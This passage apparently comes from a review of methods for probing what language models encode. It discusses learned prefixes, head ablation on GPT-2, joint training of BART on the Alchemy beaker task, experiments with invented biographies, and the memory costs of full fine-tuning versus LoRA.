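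Genewein and colleagues also have a result that favours Li and colleagues. They trained a Transformer on coins of every possible bias, then found that a prefix of six learned vectors was enough to make it predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 optimally. No prefix they tried, even one with 25 vectors, made it predict optimally for a mixture of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, but training all the weights did. A prefix on a trained model is therefore more restricted than full fine-tuning, which is a reason to prefer the frozen-model version to joint training when the aim is to find out what the model had already learned.

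### Is the method "model-free"?

Li and colleagues call their method "model-free" because it adds no separate classifier. Yet it trains a large number of parameters. For part of speech, the prefix has

200 tokens × 12 layers × 2 vectors × 768 numbers = 3,686,400,

or about 3 percent as many parameters as GPT-2 itself.

The classifiers' sizes can be estimated from their descriptions. Chance accuracy on part of speech is 2.08 percent, which implies 48 labels, so the linear probe needs about 768 × 48, or 37,000, parameters. The MLP first reduces each vector to 256 numbers and then applies a layer of 512 hidden units, for a total of about 353,000 parameters. The prefix is about ten times as large as the MLP and a hundred times as large as the linear probe.

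For semantic roles, the prefix has 20 virtual tokens and 368,640 parameters. The MLP has roughly half a million parameters, because it takes in two phrases, and the linear probe has about 101,000. The prefix scored higher than the MLP, so its success doesn't depend simply on having more parameters.

But the control task used the long prefix. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of input-output pairs a Transformer can reliably learn through a prompt at its input grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. If something similar holds for prefixes at every layer, a prefix of 20 or 50 tokens might memorise far fewer random tags and still do well on the real ones, as Hewitt and Liang's smaller MLP did.

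The formula as rearranged by He and colleagues is another reason to doubt the name. Within one attention head, the prefix's keys act as the first layer of a small neural network, the softmax as its nonlinear step, and the values as its second layer. This closely resembles an adapter, a small trainable module added to a frozen model to teach it a task. He and colleagues point out that a prefix can alter a head's output in every direction once it has at least as many tokens as the output has numbers. Each of GPT-2's 144 heads outputs 64 numbers, so a 200-token prefix is more than long enough, but a 20-token prefix can change each head's output only within a more limited space.

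So "classifier-free" would be a better description. Li and colleagues concede that their approach is "not fully parameter-free" and that the prefix may learn the task on its own. They note that the prefix scored far above chance even on the reset model, apparently because it had learned the most common label.

Li and colleagues also use the similarity to adapters to explain why the prefix was the best probe on the trained model and the worst on the reset one. A weaker probe should have done worse on both, as the linear probe did compared with the MLP. They suggest that the prefix works so closely with GPT-2's own layers that it can steer a trained network but struggles to steer a random one. This is plausible, though they say it needs further study. But it would also explain the high score on the control task, since a prefix that can use GPT-2's abilities to report a real part of speech can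 also use them to memorise a random tag.

### Finding the heads a task needs

To find out where GPT-2 processes each property, Li and colleagues trained the prefix while keeping only the 96 attention heads that served the task best. They call these 96 "essential". They then calculated a centre of gravity for each task, which is the average layer of the essential heads:

E[ℓ] = Σ_ℓ n(ℓ) · ℓ,

where n(ℓ) is the share of essential heads in layer ℓ. If half were in layer 4 and half in layer 8, the centre of gravity would be 6.

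With the prefix, the order of the tasks from the lowest layers to the highest was semantic role, coreference, constituent type, entity type and part of speech. With the MLP, whose centre of gravity comes from the weights it uses to mix the layers, the order was part of speech, constituent type, semantic role, entity type and coreference. The MLP's order matches an influential earlier finding that BERT processes syntax in lower layers than meaning. The linear probe, with heads selected in the same way as for the prefix, gave a third order. Li and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about a model's layers from a single method.

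The different orders needn't contradict each other. The MLP shows which layers' activations are useful to read, while head selection shows which layers carry out steps that the answer depends on. An early step may be essential even if the finished information appears only in later layers.

Keeping so many heads also narrows the range of the centre of gravity. Each layer has 12 heads, so 96 heads fill at least eight layers. The value can therefore range only from 4.5, if all the kept heads are in layers 1 to 8, to 8.5, if they are all in layers 5 to 12. The MLP's value can range from 1 to 12. Differences between tasks are therefore likely to be smaller for the prefix, and the order of the tasks may be more sensitive to chance.

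### Removing those heads

To test whether GPT-2 uses these properties when it predicts text, Li and colleagues removed the 96 essential heads for each task and measured the rise in language-modelling loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they also removed 96 heads at random. With all its heads, GPT-2 had a loss of 3.42. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Task | Accuracy with the 96 essential heads | Accuracy with the other 48 | Rise in loss without the essential heads |
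|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.21 | 1.9 | 3.79 |
| Constituent type | 84.61 | 7.66 | 3.75 |
| Entity type | 90.00 | 4.50 | 4.22 |
| Semantic role | 70.34 | 1.74 | 3.62 |
| Coreference | 85.50 | 58.14 | 3.97 |
| Random heads | – | – | 3.52 |

Removing the heads for entity type did the most damage, 0.70 more than removing random heads. Removing the heads for semantic role did only 0.10 more damage than removing random ones. Li and colleagues conclude that all five properties are useful for language modelling and that entity type is clearly the most important.

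The differences are small compared with the damage done by removing any 96 heads. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, removing random heads raises GPT-2's perplexity from about 31 to about 1,030, and removing the heads for entity type raises it to about 2,080. Neither model can still predict text usefully, and it isn't obvious that comparing them tells us what an intact GPT-2 relies on.

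Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing a head may also remove information unrelated to the property. Many heads probably serve several tasks. Any two sets of 96 heads out of 144 must have at least 48 in common, so no two properties can have entirely separate essential heads. The comparison with random heads also doesn't control for layer. If heads in certain layers matter more for all text, a task whose essential heads are concentrated in those layers will look important for that reason alone.

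It is also doubtful that the procedure removed the properties. Li and colleagues take the low accuracy of the remaining 48 heads as proof that it did, but their 1.9 percent on part of speech is far below the 12.58 percent from always giving the most common label. A newly trained prefix could learn to give that label even on the reset GPT-2, which suggests that they tested the old prefix without training a new one for the remaining heads. If so, the low accuracy shows only that the old prefix stopped working, and a new one might still have found the information.

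They add that a property's importance for language modelling doesn't follow its probing accuracy, in line with what Elazar and colleagues found for BERT. Their own figures support this only weakly. Ranked by accuracy, the tasks are part of speech, entity type, coreference, constituent type and semantic role. When the tasks are ranked by damage to language modelling, part of speech drops to third and the other four keep their order. The rank correlation is 0.7, and five tasks are too few to establish much either way.

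### Learned prefixes on newer models

Few researchers seem to have used learned prefixes as probes. Work on newer models still mostly uses diagnostic classifiers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) describes a linear classifier as the usual probe for linguistic features, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) likewise trains its probes on the hidden states of OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. No one seems to have replicated the study on a model from 2025 or 2026, and a replication would be valuable.

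The tuning method itself may be an obstacle. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix tuning works poorly on recent language models and proposes moving the prefix out of the attention calculation. In the original method, the more a token attends to the prefix, the less it attends to the text, as He and colleagues' formula shows. If a learned prefix failed on a newer model, the researcher would have to find out whether the model lacked the information or the prefix had been trained badly.

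The closest recent work, *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), compares probing classifiers with ordinary written prompts as tests of whether models recognise analogies. For rhetorical analogies, probes found information in open models that the same models failed to use when prompted. For analogies between stories, probes and prompts did about equally well, with a mean average precision of around 0.35. A learned prefix would be useful in such an experiment. If it succeeded where the written prompt failed, and a control task showed that it hadn't just learned the answers from its training examples, the prompt's wording might explain the failure.

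## Whether the answer shows what the model knew or what training taught it

Suppose BART reads "throw out the orange beaker" and then correctly writes, after START, that the second-to-last beaker is empty. A researcher could take this answer as support for any of four claims:

- BART encodes the fact, which means that someone could recover it from the activations without first teaching BART the task.
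- BART uses the fact, so its ordinary predictions would change if the beaker were full.
- BART can learn to report such facts quickly, from a small number of labelled examples.
- BART has the fact after training, whatever it could do before.

A model that uses a fact must encode it in some form, but it may encode a fact without using it. It may also quickly learn to output a fact it didn't encode before. The probing methods differ in whether they can test what a model encodes, what it uses, or what it can quickly learn.

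| Method | What training changes | Does the model encode it? | Does the model use it? | Can the model learn it quickly? | Does the model have it after training? | Can we tell layers apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | A separate classifier | Yes, with controls | Only with an intervention | Partly, by varying the number of labels | Only by probing the trained model too | Yes |
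| Behavioural probing | Nothing | Only if it affects the output | Yes, for the behaviour tested | No | Only by testing the trained model too | No |
| Joint-training version | All the model's weights | No | Not from the answer alone | Yes, by varying the number of labels | Yes | No |
| Frozen-model version | A prefix | Partly, with controls | Only with an intervention | Partly, by varying the number of labels | Yes, for the model with its prefix | Roughly, by removing heads |

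The entries for quick learning are "partly" for the classifier and the prefix because the language model itself learns nothing in either case. The number of labels needed shows how easily the classifier or prefix can learn the task from the model's activations.

In behavioural probing, success on test items that can't be solved by shortcuts shows that the model uses the state, but failure doesn't show that the state is missing.

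### Joint training produces a different model

The main objection to the joint-training version is that training changes the weights before the model is asked the question. A correct answer is therefore evidence about the trained model. To conclude anything about the original model, we would have to assume that training taught it only how to answer, not how to keep track of the liquids.

The Alchemy experiment gives little reason to assume that BART's answers show what it knew before training. Each pass through the data trains BART on the correct contents of 14,628 × 7 = 102,396 beakers, and Toshniwal allowed up to 100 passes. All 139 million weights can change, so BART has ample opportunity to learn the tracking itself from the labels. It may also have had little ability to track the beakers to start with. Li, Nye and Andreas's linear classifier, applied to BART before any Alchemy training,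 did only 6.6 points better than assuming that nothing had changed.

In chess we can measure the change directly, because the question about a piece's destination doesn't need a piece letter, so we can also ask it of the plain model. With 15,000 games, training with some letters raised the share of legal destinations by 14.4 percentage points, so it taught the model something about the board that the plain model hadn't learned from the moves. The letter-trained model's success in naming starting squares is therefore not a fair estimate of what the plain model knew. With 200,000 games, the letters didn't improve performance on destinations, so the letter-trained model's answers are probably a better guide to what the plain model knew.

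One reply to the objection is that the training was meant to change the model. Toshniwal presents joint training as a way to teach a language model to track people and things without altering its architecture. He notes that earlier attempts to add such knowledge left it unclear whether the model understood meaning better. Researchers can check this if the model can describe the state of those people and things on request. As an example of what can happen without such training, he cites a question Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis put to GPT-3. They told it that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and hadn't picked them up, and asked where the clothes were. GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

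This is a good reply for anyone who intends to use the trained model. An operator who queries a model's picture of the world needn't care what an earlier version knew. But the operator needs the description to match the state that guides the model's other outputs. Toshniwal and colleagues' jointly trained models still preferred an impossible instruction in more than a quarter of test cases.

The reply doesn't help with the question Toshniwal uses to introduce the experiment, which is how much a model trained only on the form of language can learn about meaning. Joint training gives BART thousands of correct descriptions of the world behind the text. Toshniwal openly treats this as an alternative setting and asks how the results change when the model has access to the state. His experiment shows that BART can learn to report the state when given the answers, but not how much of this it would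 have learned from the instructions alone.

### Training on questions changes how a model stores facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how much it matters when a model first sees the questions. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They used a program to write a six-sentence biography of each person, beginning with a sentence such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996," and six questions per person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Because the people are fictional, a model trained from scratch can learn about them only from this material.

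Allen-Zhu and Li trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in two ways. In mixed training, the model trained on everyone's biography together with questions and answers about half the people. In the other method, it trained on all the biographies first and on those questions and answers afterwards. They then tested both models on questions about the other half, which neither model had been trained on.

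The mixed-trained model answered 86.6 percent of these questions correctly. The model that met the questions afterwards answered 9.7 percent correctly.

The second model had memorised the biographies. When it continued them, it predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99 percent accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it also answered almost perfectly about the people in the training questions. It did not seem to have forgotten the other people during fine-tuning, because accuracy improved only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The one fact it could often retrieve about them was the birth date, which always came directly after the name in the biographies and which it got right 33 percent of the time.

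Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear classifiers to find where in a biography each fact becomes readable. In models trained on one biography per person and no questions, the classifiers could read the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the token just before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The models had apparently learned to produce the employer from the whole preceding text, including the birth date and the university. A question supplies only the name, which is too little information for them to produce the employer.

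When the model was instead trained on five biographies of each person, with varied wording and sentence order, the classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the biography mentioned any of them. After subsequent training on questions, the model correctly answered 96.6 percent of questions about the other half of the people.

Mixed training gave good results even with a single biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by the order in which the model learned. It first learned the answers for the people in the training questions, which also helped it to memorise their biographies. It connected this knowledge with the biographies well enough to answer questions about everyone else only later. This explanation is plausible but rests on the learning curves, since the classifiers described above were applied to models trained only on biographies.

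This is a reason for caution about both right and wrong answers in probing via prompting. Including questions from the start of training can help a model retrieve facts that it couldn't otherwise retrieve from the same biographies, so a jointly trained model's correct answers may be largely due to the joint training. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the second model could recite facts that it couldn't give in reply to a question. The LoRA result suggests that the frozen-model version could fail in the same way, since a small trained addition may not be able to retrieve a fact that the model has associated with the wrong cue.

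The effect may be smaller in Alchemy, because the contents of the beakers follow from text in BART's input, whereas the facts about invented people are stored in the model's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li also used four questions for every biography in mixed training, and higher proportions of questions gave better results.

Fine-tuning can change what a classifier finds even when the training contains no diagnostic questions. After BART had trained on the instructions alone, the linear classifier for Alchemy got 75 percent of beakers right, up from 69 percent. Training on a subject may therefore make its facts easier for a classifier to find, even without labels. A comparison between original BART and jointly trained BART would mix this effect with the effect of the state descriptions.

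Reasoning backwards from a fine-tuned model to the original requires some connection between the two. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, found one in the forward direction. They trained classifiers on 25 language models to detect seven properties, such as tense and the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, at each of 12 layers. They also fine-tuned the models on six tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. Using three of the classifier accuracies, they could predict a model's score after fine-tuning with errors 40 to 80 percent smaller than when they used random numbers instead.

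Some of this is probably luck, because there are 95,284 ways to choose three of the 84 accuracies and there were only 25 models to fit. When Zhu and colleagues used all twelve layers for one property, without that search, the errors were still 38 to 43 percent smaller on average. However, 20 of the 25 models were copies they had deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text. That damage could lower a model's scores both before and after fine-tuning, even if the two sets of scores had no closer connection. So what a model encodes before fine-tuning seems to affect how well it does afterwards, but one good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence about any particular thing it encoded.

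### When the model works out the answer only after the question

A text question may overstate what the original model knew, but a classifier can understate what a model can do if the model computes the answer only when prompted.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this with short texts about seven boxes. Each box holds up to three objects, drawn from a set of 100. The text first lists the contents and then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. The researchers mostly analysed CodeLlama-13B, repeated some of the analysis on Llama-3.1-70B, and did not fine-tune either model.

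If a model updates its representation of the world as it processes a text, its activations at the end should show where everything is. Tang and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on the vector for the last word, "the". One set of classifiers predicted which box, if any, each object was in. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question named. For objects that the text mentions, the first set was less than 30 percent accurate (chance was about 12 percent), and the second was nearly 90 percent accurate (chance was about 50 percent).

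The figure of 90 percent is less impressive than it looks. If objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, a classifier that always answers "not in this box" is right six times out of seven, or 86 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues recognise this problem in an appendix, where they also report recall (the share of objects in the box that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its positive answers that are right). For CodeLlama they give these percentages:

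| Where the classifier reads the contents of a box | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the box number in an instruction | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| At the box number in the question | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| At "the", the last word of the question | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Accuracy is almost the same in an instruction as at the end of the question, but precision is more than four times as high at the end. Tang and colleagues conclude that once the model has identified the relevant box, it collects that box's objects from across the text in parallel, at the last word. On their account, it doesn't keep an updated record of the boxes throughout the text. They trained the box-number classifiers only on the last layer, so an earlier layer might have given better results for box numbers.

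A researcher who applied a linear classifier to the instructions would therefore find little sign of what is in Box 1, although the model might answer correctly when asked. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents 91.3 percent of the time when one instruction had affected the box, and 57.3 percent when seven had. These figures are not fully comparable with the classifier results, because Tang and colleagues trained the classifiers on prompts without examples, where the same model scored only 28.8 percent after one change. Two examples can greatly change the answers without changing any weights, which is another reason not to treat a failed prompt as proof that the model lacks the information.

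The right method depends on what we want to know. The prompt reveals that the model can output what is in Box 1, an ability the classifier misses. But a correct answer to the prompt would be misleading evidence that the model tracks the contents of all the boxes as it reads. The classifier is a better test of that, although its failure is evidence only against a simple, linear encoding of the information.

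BART could also be working out the state only on request, so a correct description after START doesn't show that it had the state ready while processing the instructions. The Alchemy experiment makes this testable because START is part of the output. The encoder therefore receives the same input and produces the same vectors whether BART is about to describe the state or write the next instruction. A researcher could train the linear classifier on the encoder of a jointly trained model. If the classifier's accuracy rose from 75 percent to nearly the model's own 92.2 percent, BART would be working out most of the state before the request. If it stayed near 75 percent, the decoder would probably be working out much of the state. Toshniwal doesn't report such a test.

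Tang and colleagues also found information that a classifier could read but the model apparently did not use. When the text describes removing a jar from Box 2, classifiers can detect the removal in the vector for "jar" and, more accurately, in the vector for "2". The researchers erased this information from one vector at a time in examples that CodeLlama had answered correctly. When they erased it from the vector for "jar" in the early layers, the model again listed the jar among the box's contents. Erasing it from the vector for "2" made no difference.

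So CodeLlama seems to mark the jar as removed without using the information about which box it came from. This works on the usual test items because each object occurs in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in other situations, and wrote 300 items for each of three. In one, the hat is in Box 3 but the text says to remove it from Box 0, which should change nothing. When asked about Box 3, CodeLlama wrongly left out the hat 84 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49 percent of the time. In the cases CodeLlama got wrong, erasing the mark at the best single layer restored the hat to the answer 66 percent of the time.

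These results make it harder to interpret a high score on any state question, including those in Alchemy. Alchemy's training and test texts come from one source, and joint training rewards any rule that gives the right answer on them. A model could learn a shortcut like CodeLlama's and do well until the texts change.

### Separating reading from teaching

Several designs could separate what a model already knew from what joint training taught it. The simplest is to compare copies of the model. For Alchemy, this would mean using the same linear classifier to compare the original BART, a copy trained only on instructions, and a copy trained jointly. The instruction-only copy matters because training on instructions already makes the state easier to read from the model.

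The frozen-model version could be a second test of the first two copies. The researcher would freeze their weights and train only a prefix to produce the state descriptions. If the prefix got close to 92.2 percent of beakers right on the instruction-only copy, this would show that BART can give such answers without joint training changing its weights. The test would still need a control task, because the prefix could have learned the task itself. On a trained GPT-2, a prefix memorised many random tags. A poor result would be ambiguous, because the prefix might fail to extract information that the model has.

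Another option is to run the entire joint training on a BART with random weights. If the random model reached the same accuracy, the labels and instructions alone would be enough to teach the task, and we could infer nothing from the result about what BART had learned before. If it did much worse, we could rule out that the labels and instructions alone were enough, but we still wouldn't know which part of BART's earlier training had helped. It might have been some ability to track changes, or only a knowledge of English that made the instructions easier to learn from. Failure on a random model is also weak evidence about what a trained model can learn from labels, as the prefix results showed.

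Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment shows the value of holding out entities. The mixed-trained model had never seen a question about the people in the test, so the training answers can't have supplied their birth cities. In Alchemy, the researcher could train on descriptions of only five of the seven beakers and then ask about the other two. A correct answer would rule out habits learned from labels for those two beakers, such as giving their most common contents.

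Holding out entities doesn't rule out that training taught a general skill. A model that learns from five beakers how pouring works can apply this to the other two. Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar transfer when they trained a model on several differently worded biographies of some people. The model became much better at answering questions about other people, who still had only one biography each. Holding out a kind of event might therefore be more informative. A researcher could leave every state description that follows a mixing instruction out of the training data, then ask what a beaker contains after mixing. If BART answered correctly, it must have learned the effect of mixing from the instructions or from its earlier training.

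A label-efficiency curve shows how performance improves as the number of labelled examples grows. Voita and Titov, whose 2020 paper Zhu and colleagues list among the information-theoretic approaches to probing, turn such a curve into a single number. Imagine that one person has to send the correct labels to another, who already has the model's activations. They divide the labels into blocks. The first block of t₁ labels has to go without any help from a classifier, at a cost of log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. After each block, both people train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to shorten the next block. The total length of the message is

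L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where p_i is the probability given by the classifier trained on the first i blocks. The message is short if the classifier becomes accurate after few examples.

With 210 possible states per beaker, encoding each label in the first block takes about 7.7 bits. In a made-up example with 1,000 labels, 100 of them in the first block, suppose one classifier needs only one bit per label after that block. Its total is 771 + 900 = 1,671 bits. Suppose another needs four bits per label for the next 400 labels and one bit for each of the last 500. Its total is 771 + 1,600 + 500 = 2,871 bits. Both could end with the same accuracy, but the second had to learn much more from the labels.

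The same idea works for joint training. The researcher would repeat the training with state descriptions for 100 examples, then 1,000, up to all 14,628, and do the same with a randomly reset BART. If the pretrained model reported states well after 100 examples and the reset one needed thousands, it would be hard to argue that the labels had taught the whole task. But the experiment would only measure how many examples BART needs to learn to report the state, which wouldn't show that it had been encoding the state all along.

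Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that something close to this should be the goal of probing. An inductive bias is whatever inclines a learner towards some solutions over others before it has seen the data. They propose a Bayesian framework for measuring how much a model's representations favour a good solution to the task. This offers one way to interpret the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues left undefined. For some tasks, Immer and colleagues find that fastText, a collection of simple word vectors, can offer a better inductive bias than BERT. This might surprise people who equate ease with knowledge, since few would conclude that fastText knows more about language. A simpler representation may just make some tasks easier to learn.

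None of these designs tests whether the model uses the state when it continues the text. A researcher could test this by repeating Li, Nye and Andreas's replacement of one beaker's vectors on a jointly trained BART, then checking whether the description after START and the choice of the next instruction change. If both changed to match the new contents, this would rule out that BART had learned to describe the state as a separate skill. If only the description changed, BART would be describing a state that its ordinary predictions don't depend on.

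## Which models the method can be used on

To use joint training, a researcher needs access to the model's weights and enough computing power to retrain it. Toshniwal warned in 2022 that the computing power required might make fine-tuning infeasible for models like GPT-3. OpenAI also kept GPT-3's weights private, so outside researchers couldn't use joint training on it even if they had enough hardware.

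### How much memory full fine-tuning takes

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 GB at two bytes each. Training takes much more. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count the memory needed for each parameter when training uses Adam, a standard optimiser:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how changing the weight would affect the loss
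- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running statistics that Adam keeps about the gradient

The total is 16 bytes, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. For GPT-3, this comes to

175 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes,

or 2.8 TB. Toshniwal and colleagues trained BART on V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each. BART-base needs about 2.2 GB by the same count, so one GPU was plenty. GPT-3 would need 88 of them, before leaving any room for activations.

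In the simplest multi-GPU arrangement, every GPU keeps a full copy of the weights, gradients and statistics. ZeRO stores only a part of them on each GPU, so 1,024 GPUs could hold the 16 TB needed for a trillion-parameter model, with 16 GB on each.

People with access to the weights could already fine-tune GPT-3 before Toshniwal wrote his thesis. Hu, Shen and colleagues did so at Microsoft, and *LoRA* (2021) reports a speed of 32.5 tokens per second on each V100. An Alchemy example has roughly 150 tokens, including both state descriptions, so one pass through the 14,628 examples is about 2.2 million tokens. At that speed, 88 GPUs would finish a pass in 13 minutes and the maximum of 100 passes in about 21 hours. The computation for a small diagnostic task is therefore manageable even at this size, but getting enough GPUs at once to hold the model is harder.

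### Training a small addition to the weights

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this memory cost. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher chooses a small r and trains only A and B, which together form an adapter. B starts at zero, so the model's predictions are unchanged when training begins.

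In GPT-3, the matrix that produces the queries in one layer has 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. With r = 4, the adapter for this matrix has

4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304

weights, or 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which gives about 18.9 million trained weights, or 0.01 percent of the model. They report that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better on four families of models, including GPT-3.

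The fixed weights must stay in memory because every prediction uses them, but they need no gradients, higher-precision copies or Adam statistics. Hu and colleagues report that memory use fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the weights alone. Since 1.2 TB is less than half of 2.8 TB, they presumably stored some of the gradients, copies or statistics more compactly or outside the GPUs. The frozen-model version's learned prefix also takes little memory to train, although Hu and colleagues found prefixes hard to optimise.

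Quantisation reduces memory use further by storing the fixed weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, while the adapter stays at higher precision. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) reports that the two techniques together make it possible to fine-tune generative models in less than 8 GB of memory. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, so a researcher who probes a quantised model should check that it still makes the same ordinary predictions as the original.

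The table gives the memory for the weights and, in full fine-tuning, for everything that training stores about them.

| Parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 112 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 32 billion | 512 GB | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| 175 billion | 2.8 TB | 350 GB | 88 GB |
| 480 billion | 7.7 TB | 960 GB | 240 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 2 TB | 500 GB |

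These figures are minimums because they leave out the adapter, which is small, and the activations, which can be large. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a 100-billion-parameter model processing 32 texts at a time needs about 60 GB for activations, even when some of them are recomputed to save memory.

Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would require at least 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. LoRA would require at least 25 with 16-bit weights, or seven with 4-bit weights. So a research group with one eight-GPU server could in principle train an adapter for it, though with little memory to spare. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters, uses 35 billion per token. This saves computation, but the other weights still have to be stored.

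Most researchers still lack the hardware for full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuning models with over 100 billion parameters still requires terabytes of memory and large GPU clusters, while LoRA lets individuals fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer GPU. LoRA has therefore made joint training practical on many models, provided that an adapter can learn the task.

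### Models whose weights are private

Anyone with the hardware can train an open-weight model, within the terms of its licence. To train a closed model, a researcher depends on its owner. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload example texts and then query the trained model. OpenAI began offering this for GPT-3 in 2021, so an outsider could have trained GPT-3 to describe beakers without seeing its weights. But a company can restrict the service to certain models or withdraw it, however efficient training methods become.

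A fine-tuning service may also be too limited for the full procedure. To score all 210 descriptions of a beaker, the researcher needs the probability of each one, including those the model wouldn't generate itself. If the service returns only the model's own answer, the researcher has to use freely generated text instead. The researcher also can't repeat the training on a copy with random weights, and may not know whether the company trained all the weights or only an adapter.

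### When to teach the model the question

How much it matters that the researcher must choose the question in advance depends on when the model learns the task.

A developer can include the task in pretraining, so that the model learns it together with language modelling. This helped greatly in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies. But if the developer left out a question, adding it would mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. The developer would also need to train a second model without the task for comparison.

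Teaching the task later leaves the earlier model available for comparison and gives the researcher more time to choose a question. But training on narrow material can damage the model's other abilities. In joint training, the ordinary language-modelling examples partly protect against this, but the Alchemy examples are all about beakers. Toshniwal and colleagues measured perplexity only on Alchemy texts, so we don't know whether BART still handled other kinds of text as well as before.

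Adapters let the researcher put off the choice even longer, because each new question can have its own adapter. Hu and colleagues' adapters for GPT-3 are 35 MB each, so a hundred of them add 3.5 GB to the model's 350 GB, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take up 35 TB. The researcher can restore the original weights by subtracting BA, or keep the adapter separate and switch it off.

However, switching the adapter off removes the model's training on the question, and leaving it on may change the model's behaviour in other ways. A researcher could ask for the contents of the beakers with the adapter on, then switch it off and let the original model choose the next instruction. If its instructions usually fit the descriptions, this would be some evidence that the original model keeps track of the same facts, though not conclusive evidence, because the adapter might have learned to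 work out the contents by itself.

### Code World Model

The largest test of training on written states so far may be Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta released in September 2025. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *CWM*, wanted to build a better programming model rather than probe an existing one, but their training closely resembles RAS. The text alternates between lines of Python and descriptions of the program's variables, separated by special tokens. If x is 3 and the next line is y = x + 1, the description after that line gives y as 4 and replaces x with an ellipsis, because x hasn't changed.

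Python is well suited to this because the interpreter supplies the correct program state as it runs the code, and a fixed rule writes that state out as text. Copet and colleagues recorded more than 120 million functions this way, and used another language model to rewrite 75 million of the recordings in ordinary English.

The researchers first trained CWM on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion in a stage they call mid-training. Of the mid-training data, 30 percent was about how programs and computer systems behave, including the recorded programs and 3 million sessions in which a software agent tried to fix code. Another 40 percent was general code, and the last 30 percent was the same kinds of data as in the first stage. The researchers found they needed this last part to maintain the model's performance on standard tests. Both stages ran on 2,048 H100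 GPUs.

On CruxEval, a set of short Python functions, 96.9 percent of the trained model's descriptions of states matched the true state exactly, and the model predicted the function's final output correctly 88.0 percent of the time. Training on verbalised states therefore works on a model far larger than BART, at least when a program can generate the correct answers.

This task is easier than the one in Alchemy, though, because CWM writes down the state after every line and can work out each new state from the last one and a single line of code. BART has to report the beakers' contents after as many as four instructions without writing anything in between. Copet and colleagues also tested CWM in a way closer to this, by having it give the function's output immediately. Its accuracy was 58.1 percent, compared with 87.7 percent when it wrote out every step under the same sampling settings.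 The unfamiliar format may explain some of the difference, since CWM reached 66.6 percent when it gave the output directly in response to an ordinary prompt with a few examples. But most of its success seems to depend on writing the intermediate states.

The researchers trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to find out what the recordings contributed. The table gives percentages for predicting a function's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and fixing real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified collection.

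| Data added in mid-training | Output | Input | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and recorded programs | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, recorded programs and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on the recorded programs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on program outputs by 29.3 points. The gain carried over from the special format to an ordinary question, which is encouraging for probing. But the share of software problems the model fixed fell by 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. Training on the agent sessions did improve repairs, probably because the sessions are much more like the repair task.

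People outside Meta can't make the same comparison on the full-sized model, because Meta released no version from before the model trained on program states. The released versions come from the end of mid-training and from two later stages.

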